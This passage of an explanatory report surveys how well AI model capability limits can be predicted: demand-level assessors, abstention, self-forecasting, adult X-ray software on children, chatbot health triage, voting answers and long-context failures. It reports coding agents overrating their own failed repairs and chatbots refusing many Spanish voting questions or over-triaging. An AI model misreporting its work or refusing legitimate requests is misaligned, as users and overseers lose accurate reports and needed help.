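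The demand levels helped most on unfamiliar material, where a customer most needs a forecast. On unfamiliar benchmarks, predictions from the embeddings were slightly worse than chance, presumably because words associated with hard questions in one benchmark were not in another. But even the predictions from demand levels were wrong in about a quarter of pairs, rating a question the model failed as more likely to be answered correctly than one it got right.

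The results also differ between models. For GPT-4o on unfamiliar benchmarks, the demand levels scored 0.826 and the fine-tuned Llama 0.740. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 and one of the first models to reason at length before answering, they scored 0.710 and 0.704. The demand levels were still much better calibrated for o1, with an error of 0.015 against 0.095. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker result mainly to a shortage of items hard enough to make such models fail. If they are right, adding harder items would help. Until someone does, the method is least informative about the kind of model that people now use most.

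Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, puts the accuracy of predictions on new tasks at about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This figure seems to be the AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.882 for GPT-4o and 0.870 for Llama. An AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of the predictions were right. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the AUROC was lower, at 0.826 for GPT-4o and 0.818 for Llama.

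An operator could use an assessor to set a boundary by accepting only requests with a predicted success rate of at least 90%. The calibration charts in the supplement show that, on familiar tasks, o1's assessor gave such a prediction for 8,926 of the 16,108 items (55%), and GPT-4o's did so for 35%. Since the predictions were well calibrated, the models would have succeeded on more than 90% of the accepted items. But o1 got 84% of all the items right, so the rule would also have rejected many requests that o1 could handle. The assessor could not distinguish those requests from the ones o1 would get wrong.

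The 90% here also describes a group of similar requests. The model might get each request right nine times in ten, or it might always get nine of the ten requests right and always get the other one wrong. Telling these cases apart requires repeated attempts at the same request.

### How much of the prediction comes from the 18 scales?

Zhou and colleagues also tried a method that takes less work than scoring every request on 18 scales. They asked GPT-4o to rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5. An assessor given only this rating reached an AUROC of 0.729 on familiar tasks and about 0.70 on unfamiliar benchmarks. An assessor given the full set of scales reached 0.839 on familiar tasks, but its lead on unfamiliar benchmarks was only about 0.05. Unlike a single difficulty rating, the scales can also suggest why a model will fail. If a request demands too much specialist knowledge, for example,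 an operator can attach a reference document.

Some of the predictive power comes from the way people write tests. An assessor given only three of the 19 numbers (how unusual the item was, how long it took and how easy it was to guess) reached an AUROC of 0.742 on familiar tasks and 0.644 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Real users rarely ask multiple-choice questions, so the guessing number would be much less useful for their requests. However, removing all three numbers from the full assessor lowered its AUROC only slightly, from 0.839 to 0.827 on familiar tasks and from 0.747 to 0.731 on unfamiliar benchmarks.

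Another version needed no training. It compared the model's ability with the request's demand on each scale, turned each difference into a probability with a standard S-shaped curve, and averaged the results. Its best AUROC was 0.757, with a calibration error of 0.106. A customer could make this calculation from a published ability profile, without access to the developer's test results. It would roughly rank requests by their difficulty for the model, but its probabilities would be off by about ten percentage points on average, too much to support a promise of 95% success.

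### How well do these measurements apply to current models and real requests?

The 15 models are old. The newest version of o1 in the study dates from December 2024, and the researchers ran it at its "low" setting for reasoning effort. Current models are far stronger, and the battery already had few questions that were hard for the models it covered. Only 13 items required level 5 understanding of other minds without placing a higher demand on some other ability. A model that got all 13 right could still fail on about a fifth of such items.

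Some ability scores were above 5, the top of the scale. To fit the curve there, the researchers assumed that success would fall to zero at level 20 and gave this assumption half of the total weight. A strong model's ability score therefore depends partly on a guess about untested tasks. Zhou and colleagues proposed a second set of rubrics for the hardest items, running from 5 to 10+. In 2026, the researchers were still offering the first version of the battery on the project page, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, and asking others to contribute new benchmarks, levels and scales.

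Such measurements seem to age faster in some subjects than in others. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of openly available models to estimate the score that 98% of models stay below for a given amount of computing in initial training. They call this score a capability boundary, though it describes a whole class of models and not the inputs that one model can handle. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models that fell below a boundary fitted to earlier models was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, later models kept exceeding the boundary. A buyer's idea of what a model of a given size can do may therefore go out of date faster in mathematics than in subjects that depend mainly on knowledge. A measurement of one particular version stays valid as long as the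 developer doesn't change that version.

Using GPT-4o to rate the items raises a different concern, because it also helped to mark the answers and was one of the 15 models. Its ratings were sometimes plainly wrong. For a question about the results of fertilisation, the human raters put the demand for applied science at 0 and GPT-4o put it at 4, possibly because it confused applied science with biology.

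In the *Nature* supplement, Zhou and colleagues gave several reasons to think such mistakes matter little overall. GPT-4o was no more likely to fail on items where its ratings differed from human ratings. Its ratings barely changed when the researchers shuffled the options in 200 multiple-choice questions. They also repeated the scoring with DeepSeek-V3, and the resulting assessors were almost as good, at 0.835 on familiar tasks and 0.739 on unfamiliar benchmarks. With a much smaller Llama model, the assessors were somewhat worse, at 0.803 and 0.714. The method evidently does not depend on GPT-4o, although it needs a fairly capable rater.

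The group that designed the method ran these checks, using the same 16,108 items and 15 models. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring models' propensities as well as their abilities, uses the scales' demand levels to predict risk before a model answers and to diagnose when other signs of reliability fail. This makes the scales more useful but does not replicate the original results. The most valuable replication would be by a separate group, on current models and requests from real users.

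Real requests differ from the test items in ways that probably make prediction harder. Every item was in text and had one correct answer that a program could check. The researchers left out tasks that call for long passages or have several valid answers, which excluded most letters, plans and advice. They also removed the most ambiguous questions because ambiguity would have added noise, but users often ask ambiguous questions, and recognising the ambiguity is often part of answering well. Most of the models were tested without standing instructions, while a company that builds a product usually adds its own, often with tools and reference documents.

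A company could close some of this gap by applying the rubrics to its own users' requests. If a firm's letter-drafting program mostly receives requests at levels 2 and 3, the firm can learn little about how well a model will handle them from its failures on olympiad problems. The firm would still have to decide what counts as a good letter, have people mark a few hundred, and compare the assessor's forecasts with those marks. If the forecasts proved accurate, the firm could use them to decide which requests to send to a person. If they did not, it would still have a few hundred marked letters drafted for its actual users, the sample that the simplest method requires.

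## Can a model tell when an input is beyond it?

If a model could recognise the requests it would get wrong and decline them, the precision of its label would matter much less. A hospital would not need to know in advance whether its chest X-ray program could read intensive-care images, because the program would decline the ones it could not read. This approach relies on the model's own signs of confidence rather than on an external assessor. These signs may be a stated percentage, the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, or patterns in its internal activity.

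### Answering less often to make fewer mistakes

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970 on weighing the cost of a mistake against the cost of rejecting a case. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = P(confidence ≥ τ)

selective risk = P(wrong | confidence ≥ τ)

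Coverage is the share of requests that the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose the X-ray program reads ten images, ranked here by its confidence. The numbers are invented.

| Confidence | Reading | Coverage with the threshold here | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | right | 10% | 0% |
| 97% | right | 20% | 0% |
| 95% | right | 30% | 0% |
| 93% | right | 40% | 0% |
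| 90% | wrong | 50% | 20% |
| 85% | right | 60% | 17% |
| 80% | right | 70% | 14% |
| 70% | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 60% | right | 90% | 22% |
| 55% | wrong | 100% | 30% |

With no threshold, the program gets three of the ten images wrong. A threshold of 80% leaves one mistake in seven readings. Avoiding every mistake takes a threshold of 93%, which sends six images to a radiologist, including three that the program would have read correctly. A stricter threshold can also increase the selective risk, as happens between 80% and 90%, because the program gave high confidence to one of its mistakes.

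The program's average confidence is 82% and its accuracy is 70%, so it is overconfident by 12 points. Subtracting 12 points from every confidence would correct the average but leave the ranking, and therefore the last two columns, unchanged. An operator can compensate for overconfidence by choosing the threshold from marked cases instead of taking the percentages literally. But no threshold can separate the program's mistakes from its successes if it ranks both equally highly.

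*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes one way to choose a threshold. The operator calculates an upper bound on the error rate at each threshold, then picks the one that accepts the most answers while keeping the bound below a target. This method requires far more than ten cases.

How much a model gains from abstaining depends on the confidence signal and the test. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a small Qwen model checked its own answers to school science questions. When it abstained on the 20% of questions with the lowest confidence, its error rate on the rest was 27.1% using this self-check as the confidence signal, compared with 36.9% using the average probability of the words in each answer. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the self-check lowered the error rate only from 44.4%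 to 39.5%, and the total probability of the words worked better.

### Can models forecast their own success?

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. They switched off step-by-step reasoning so that no model could solve a task before giving its estimate. All the models were overconfident, although most could rank the tasks better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to rank tasks better, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

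In a second experiment, each model received nine job offers in turn, earning $1 for correct code and losing $1 for incorrect code. On average it could do half the jobs, so accepting all of them would break even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began accepting only about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost nothing. Sonnet had become no better at distinguishing the jobs it could do from those it couldn't, but it already ranked them well enough to profit from being more selective. Rejecting half the offers at random would only have broken even.

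Barkan and colleagues tested whether models forecast their own success better as they work through a task. They ran ten models on 499 software repairs and asked for a new forecast after every action. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked, while the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Four of the ten models ranked the repairs by likelihood of success significantly better at the end than at the start. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on repairs they went on to complete, but it also rose slowly on those they went on to fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

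More recent studies have found newer models to be overconfident, sometimes by a very wide margin. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents judge finished repairs made by the same underlying model. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, with models small enough to run on a consumer device, on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of settling open conjectures in geometric analysis.

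| Model | Task and time of forecast | Forecast minus actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Repairs, afterwards | 38 points (73% against 35%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Repairs, afterwards | 55 points (77% against 22%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Repairs, afterwards | 34 points (61% against 27%) |
| GLM-5.2 | Commands, beforehand | 13 points, or 15 on a harder set |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Commands, beforehand | 38 points, or 41 on a harder set |
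| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Conjectures, beforehand | 51 points (62% against 10%) |

The tasks differ too much to rank the models by these gaps. The last gap is also partly due to selection, since GPT-5.6 chose the conjectures itself and listed only those it gave at least a 50% chance. Such a list tends to include problems whose difficulty the model underestimated.

GPT-5.6's forecasts would still help a mathematician with little time choose which conjectures to start with. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. The comparison is rough because there were only nine successes, and most attempts failed even in the higher-rated group.

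A model can produce a useful ranking without being able to predict its own limits. Suvarna and colleagues describe a task for which GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. Both forecasts may have reflected how hard the task looked, with little adjustment for which model was attempting it. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) makes the related point that scores pooled over easy and hard tasks mix real foresight with differences in difficulty.

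Better instructions help somewhat. Kaddour and colleagues reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points by telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs. In an ordinary review, the agent gave one failed repair an 85% chance of being correct. When told to look for bugs, it found that a later step would drop the new data and gave the repair a 25% chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered confidence about equally for good and bad repairs, and a statistical correction would have improved calibration more. Asking several models for a second opinion is no safeguard either. Before any work began, all three models made the same pass-or-fail forecast on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

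### Abstaining on questions of fact

Models have become much better at declining factual questions they cannot answer. The AA-Omniscience test subtracts a model's percentage of wrong answers from its percentage of right ones, with no penalty for declining. In late 2025, four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a harder version from October, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54.

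The test also reports how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The lowest rate is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon's rate is 11%. Together with its score, and ignoring partial answers, this implies that it answers about 63% of the questions and gets 7% of those wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right (68%), but its score of 46 implies that it answers about 90% and gets roughly a quarter of those wrong.

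Users might prefer Fable if they can check the answers and Carbon if they cannot. But Carbon's lower error rate does not prove that it judges its own limits better, because a model can usually lower its error rate by answering fewer questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing methods at the same coverage. Here that would mean finding Fable's error rate on the 63% of questions where it was most confident.

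A newer version can also be less cautious. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on factual questions than Mythos 5 did. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

### Rating a whole task and rating a single case

A company choosing a model wants to know whether the model is good at a kind of task and whether a particular answer is right. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2025) studied both questions on 316 prediction tasks from 31 datasets. The tasks included predicting flight delays and whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The models saw no solved examples.

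When the researchers described a task and asked the models to rate their own skill at it, the smaller models' ratings had little or no relation to their results. GPT-4o's ratings were somewhat informative. How much a model's predictions varied from case to case was a better guide. A model that predicts much the same risk for every patient is probably bad at the task, and a company can check for this without knowing the outcomes.

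Confidence on single cases was more useful. The models tended to be more accurate when they gave a probability close to 0 or 1, even when their probabilities were consistently too high or too low. But the AUROC for using confidence to tell right predictions from wrong ones ranged from about 0.4, worse than chance, to nearly 0.9. It was highest on tasks that the model did well, so confidence is a poor safeguard for a company that has chosen the wrong task for its model.

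The study also casts doubt on labels that name only a subject. For GPT-4o mini, differences between datasets explained 19% of the variation in performance, or 53% after allowing for how predictable each outcome was. The model could do well on one question about a group of patients and no better than chance on another about the same group.

### Signs of failure before the answer

A model's reasoning or internal activity may be a better sign of whether a question is beyond it than the confidence percentage it states. *Stop Before You Fail* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) looked for such signs in four openly available reasoning models working on competition mathematics. The researchers counted confident phrases such as "I think it's correct" and uncertain ones such as "I'm not 100% sure". When the uncertain phrases were more common, the final answer was wrong every time. In one model, this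 signal was already strong after the first 2% of the reasoning.

Another signal was present before the reasoning began. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity as it processed the last token of the question, and trained a simple classifier on these recordings to predict whether the model would succeed. On questions not used in training, the classifier was right about 97% to 99% of the time.

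They then used both signals to cut off hopeless attempts and have the model outline a possible approach instead. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the better method for each model used 63% to 94% fewer tokens on the questions it failed. Overall accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points. Simply telling the models to abstain when a question was beyond them had almost no effect.

These gains may not carry over to other work. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the signals may partly reflect how difficult a question is. Nearly all the failures involved running out of space, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise questions that need long solutions. The main tests covered only mathematics, though smaller tests on programming and science gave similar results. The methods require either a full record of the reasoning or access to the model's internals, and many commercial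 services provide neither.

### Why confidence is least reliable on unfamiliar inputs

An operator most needs a warning when a request differs from the cases used to train the model or set its threshold. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) created such cases by replacing the passage a question depended on with one that did not support any answer. A common method, which measures whether a model's repeated answers agree in meaning, still answered most of the questions in a conversational dataset, while the paper's own method answered between 3.6% and 7.6% of them. On a set of trivia questions, however, the paper's method rarely answered even with the right passage, so its refusals there were of little use.

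Models can also fail to tell when ordinary office work is beyond them. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on 41 questions about invented financial documents. Accuracy fell by between 4 and 18 points when the relevant files were mixed with irrelevant ones. The models stated much the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, so an analyst who accepted only high-confidence answers would have had little protection against errors. The test was small, and several of its conclusions depend on how the automatic grader marked the answers.

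A model's confidence usually measures how likely its answer is to be right, assuming it has correctly identified the kind of case. The thymus, a gland in the chest, is normally large in infants and can look like a tumour on an X-ray. A program trained only on adults might report an infant's thymus as a mass with 97% confidence. The same reading might well be right for an adult with the same shadow, and the program was never trained to treat infants differently, so a strict confidence threshold would let the mistake through.

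The same problem undermines a threshold that the hospital has carefully set using adult patients. Suppose the program misreads 2% of the adult images it accepts and 40% of the infant images it accepts. If 50 of every 1,000 accepted images show infants, the program will make 19 mistakes on adults and 20 on infants. Its error rate will nearly double to 3.9%, yet its confidence may not fall. A rule that it may read only adults' X-rays would prevent the 20 mistakes on infants, because the hospital can take the patient's age from the record without relying on the program's judgement.

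## Where do declared domain and measured competence diverge in deployed systems?

Some makers of chest X-ray software set an age limit. Researchers tested one such program on children below the limit, and it read many of their X-rays well. Chatbots show the opposite pattern when they answer questions about health or voting. Developers invite these questions, but a substantial share of the answers fall short. Language models can also fail on inputs well within the length their developers advertise.

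### Adult X-ray software on children

The Korean company Lunit sells INSIGHT CXR, which scores a chest X-ray from 0 to 100 for each of ten kinds of finding. Lunit trained it on 262,445 X-rays of adults, and its EU certificate covers people aged 14 and over. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) ran the program on X-rays of 958 children aged 2 to 14 at a hospital in Freiburg, Germany. A radiologist read each image using the child's other records, and a second radiologist helped settle any disagreement with the original hospital report. The radiologists found at least one relevant abnormality in 200 of the children.

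The program flagged 175 of those 200 (87.5%) and raised a false alarm for 134 of the other 758 (18%). Its AUROC was 0.94, so an abnormal image would outscore a normal one 94% of the time. Some of the false alarms came from a threshold meant for adults. Lunit recommends treating any score above 15 as a finding, but the best threshold for these children was 44.5. With that threshold, the program would have raised about 58 false alarms but missed 40 abnormal X-rays instead of 25. The researchers chose the threshold using these same images, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

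The program's accuracy varied with the child's age and the finding. It correctly cleared 90% of normal X-rays from children aged 7 to 14, but only 74% from those aged 2 to 6. It detected 122 of 144 consolidations (areas where fluid or other material fills the lung), but only 10 of 24 cases of atelectasis (collapse of part of the lung). It detected all six cases of a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs), but also gave 71 false alarms for that finding. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the program may sometimes mistake a young child's thymus for a widened mediastinum or an enlarged heart. In a ten-year-old who had had a rib tumour, the program highlighted the right place but labelled it as three lung findings, the closest matches among the ten it can report.

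Lunit is listed among the authors' affiliations, although the paper says the company gave only technical support. Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, tested the same program on 2,273 X-rays of patients up to age 18, including infants. It caught only 67% of the abnormalities. When the researchers excluded enlarged hearts and children aged two or under, it caught 86%, and the share of normal results it correctly identified as normal rose from 91% to 98%.

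For school-age children, then, the program can do much of the work that its certificate excludes, provided that the hospital can accept it missing about one abnormal X-ray in eight. The exclusion of infants reflects a weakness in the program. A hospital cannot learn of this difference from the words "14 and over".

Other programs trained on adult scans have mostly done worse on children. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of such programs used without modification, and all but two reported a drop in performance. Programs that caught 68% to 100% of lung nodules in adults caught 26% to 68% in children. On every type of task, the programs performed worst on children aged two or under. Several of the studies shared patients, so there are fewer than 20 independent results, but hospitals still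 have good reason to test any such program on children before relying on it.

A label that includes children does not guarantee that the product was tested on them. Laborie and colleagues cite a count of 149 AI medical products labelled for use in children in 2024. Makers had included children in the validation data for 28 of them and used only adults for 22, and there was no information on the other 99. A hospital that used Lunit's program off-label on a ten-year-old could therefore have better evidence than one using some of these products as labelled.

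### Chatbots as a source of health advice

*CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests the advice that language models give patients, cites a poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. OpenAI's usage policy restricts tools that give tailored medical advice without a licensed professional, yet the company launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), ChatGPT Health gives health guidance to the public, including how urgently to seek care.

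In diagnosis, language models have outperformed the professionals whose involvement such a policy requires. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a model working alone solved diagnosis problems better than physicians did, including physicians who had a model to help them. Those with a model did only marginally better than those without. The model can therefore name a disease from a prepared description, although it is not declared to be for that, but a patient at home has to write the description and then decide what to do with the answer.

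Bean and colleagues studied the medical decisions people make at home in a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a patient should consider. The team assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or any method they would normally use at home, which for most meant searching the internet or relying on what they already knew. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

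| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models, during conversations with participants | 66% to 73% | not measured |
| Participants using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Some of the loss occurred because participants left out necessary information, as they did in their first message in 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely. More was lost when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models proposed an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists were 39% correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the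 other to lie down in a dark room.

The participants without an assigned chatbot had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, and they chose the right course of action about as often. A developer who declared these models fit to help the public identify an illness would be overclaiming, even though the models could identify the illness on their own.

The developer would not have learned of the problem from the usual tests. A model could score above 80% on medical licensing exam questions that matched a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models acting as patients, the simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard.

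The trial is a limited guide for anyone choosing a chatbot today, because it tested models from 2024 and its participants were acting out an illness described to them. A person in pain might give a fuller or more confused account.

### Missed emergencies

The best-known test of ChatGPT Health itself involved no human users. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave it 60 written cases in 16 variants each, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians article *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. The chatbot did well on cases of intermediate urgency, but it recommended too little care in 52% of emergencies and too much in 65% of non-urgent cases.

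The emergency result is weaker evidence than it looks. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that it rests on just four cases, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each case had 16 variants, which changed details such as the patient's race and gender, and ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 33 of the 64 responses. Because the responses all come from the same four cases, they are far from 64 independent tests. ChatGPT Health got three of the four cases right in their standard variants.

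The required answer format also mattered. The original prompts instructed the chatbot to pick one of four urgency levels without asking clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the standard variants on six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and changed the format. They did not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region.

| Wording of the four emergency cases | Form of the answer | Urgency underestimated |
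|---|---|---|
| Original | one of four levels | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | one of four levels | 21% |

Every free-text answer behind the 50% advised the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no level for that, so the graders recorded it as "within 24 to 48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". A doctor might still consider same-day care too slow for a severe asthma attack, but it is much better advice than waiting 24 to 48 hours. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, free text had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency level when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in free text.

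These results leave the size of any overclaim uncertain. They don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe in emergencies, and four cases would be too few to show that even if it had got them all right. On the standard variants of all 60 cases, ChatGPT Health did no better than the six general models. Its answers fell within the range the doctors accepted 80% of the time, compared with 82% for the general models.

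Too much caution may be the more common fault. In one part of *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 recognised all 28 emergencies they received, but chose the right level of urgency in only 42% and 46% of cases overall, mostly because they rated less urgent cases too high. This might be acceptable to a clinic that wanted to catch emergencies, but not to one that used the chatbot to reduce unnecessary visits. With only 28 emergencies tested, the perfect score is also compatible with a true miss rate of up to 12%.

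### When, where and how to vote

Developers openly declare answering questions about voting as a use for their models. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic noted that people ask its chatbot Claude when, where and how to vote, and said that accurate and impartial answers could help democracy. It also advised users to check anything important against official sources. Before the US midterm elections in November, it tested whether Claude would search the web when asked about them. Sonnet 4.6 searched in response to 95% of more than 600 prompts, and Anthropic concluded that users were consistently being directed to current information.

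That test measured whether Claude looked for an answer. Outside researchers have also tested whether the answers were right. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report from the nonprofit Institute for Strategic Dialogue, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 15 voter questions for each of ten states in June, with web search on. They checked the responses against reference answers they had compiled from official sources. Sonnet 4.6 was accurate and complete on 64% of the English questions. The two tests used different questions, but the 31-percentage-point gap between the results suggests that searching often did not produce a complete answer.

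Across the six models, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% got the main point right but omitted something a voter might need, such as a deadline, and 12% were outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, at 89%, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, at 61%. Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as 4 November, a day late. The researchers had chosen states with recent or disputed changes to voting rules, so accuracy nationwide may be higher. They also asked each question only once, which makes small differences between models unreliable.

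Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported on a second test, run closer to the election, of seven chatbots and AI search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which reflect what people type. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained an outdated or wrong fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

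Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that two companies objected to such a test in 2024, telling the outlet that it had missed their election safeguards because it had used the interface meant for software developers. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for five of their six models. The objection has some merit, since Claude's consumer website, for example, shows a banner that sends people with questions about registration or polling places to a nonpartisan voting service. But other companies build products through the developer interface, and a voter using one of those would not see Anthropic's banner.

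Better data can help only with the questions it covers. On 20 October, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now drew on information about registration, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, a group that compiles it with election officials. Nine days later, Schaul and Duncan's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026) reported a Washington Post test of six chatbots on addresses in every US county. ChatGPT gave one Missouri address a Senate race that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The Post cited these mistakes as evidence that the companies' data partnerships had failed to prevent significant errors. However, OpenAI's description of its partnership covers how to vote and does not mention lists of candidates. Compiling a full guide to every race at an address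 also requires much more than giving a registration deadline. Most users would probably not know that the chatbot had better support for answering questions about deadlines than for compiling voter guides.

Performance also varies by language. OpenAI said its voting information was available "across languages", but in June, before that information was added, every model did worse in Spanish. De la Fuente and colleagues found that the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, and outdated or wrong answers rose from 12% to 18%. GPT-5.5 lost only 7 points, while Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%. In Gardner's test, 32% of Spanish questions about voting received a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Declining is safer than giving the wrong date, but it still leaves Spanish speakers with less help from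 a service that is supposed to work in their language.

Even so, chatbots answer such questions much better than they did. In a test that Fortune (2024) reported during that year's presidential primaries, election officials and AI researchers rated more than half of the answers from five models inaccurate, and some models sent voters to polling places that did not exist. The 2024 and 2026 tests used different questions and standards, so they don't show exactly how much chatbots have improved. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI search before the midterms, also found that accuracy was improving. The remaining problems it reported were mostly incomplete and inconsistent answers, and States United added that answers often failed to send voters to official sources.

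### Long documents and long lists

Developers state the exact size of a language model's context window, the largest amount of text, in tokens, that the model can take in at once. Older tests found that models often could not use all of that text equally well, though customers may assume they can. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews several of these tests. One, RULER, covered 17 models with advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, and only half of them still performed satisfactorily at that length.

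Another, NoLiMa, used questions that shared no wording with the passage containing the answer, so the model could not find the passage by matching words. It tested 13 models with advertised windows of at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, at most a quarter of the advertised window, 11 of the 13 had lost more than half of their accuracy on short texts. GPT-4o was one of the exceptions, but it still fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

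More recent models have trouble with the number of items in a text as well as its length. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on eight simple tasks, such as deciding whether a film review was positive. The researchers first gave the models each item separately and kept only the items that every model got right. They then put between 2 and 2,000 of these items into one prompt and asked for a total, such as the number of positive reviews.

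Success rates declined slightly at around 20 to 100 items and noticeably above 200, and fell below 20% at 2,000. Across all list sizes, GPT-5 averaged 82% success, Gemini 3.1 Pro 80% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 60%. Shuffling the items made little difference. When the researchers separated the effects of item count and text length, item count mattered more.

The collapse may be less dramatic than it sounds, because only an exactly correct total counted as a success. Suppose that a model misjudges one item in 1,000, that its mistakes are independent, and that any mistake spoils the total. Its chance of getting a list of n items right is then

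0.999^n

| Items in the list | Chance of a correct total |
|---|---|
| 20 | 98% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 2,000 | 14% |

This simple model assumes constant accuracy on each item, yet it produces roughly the pattern that Chen and colleagues observed, a slight decline followed by a collapse. It cannot be the full explanation, because at 2,000 items, nearly 30% of the outputs in one of their experiments were too badly formed for the program to read, and some inputs exceeded the model's context window. A shop owner who wants to know roughly what share of 2,000 reviews are positive could still get a useful answer from a model that nearly always fails this test, but an accountant who needs an exact total could not. For the accountant, the model can reliably handle less than its context window suggests, and the remedy is to split the list or have the model write a program to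 process it.

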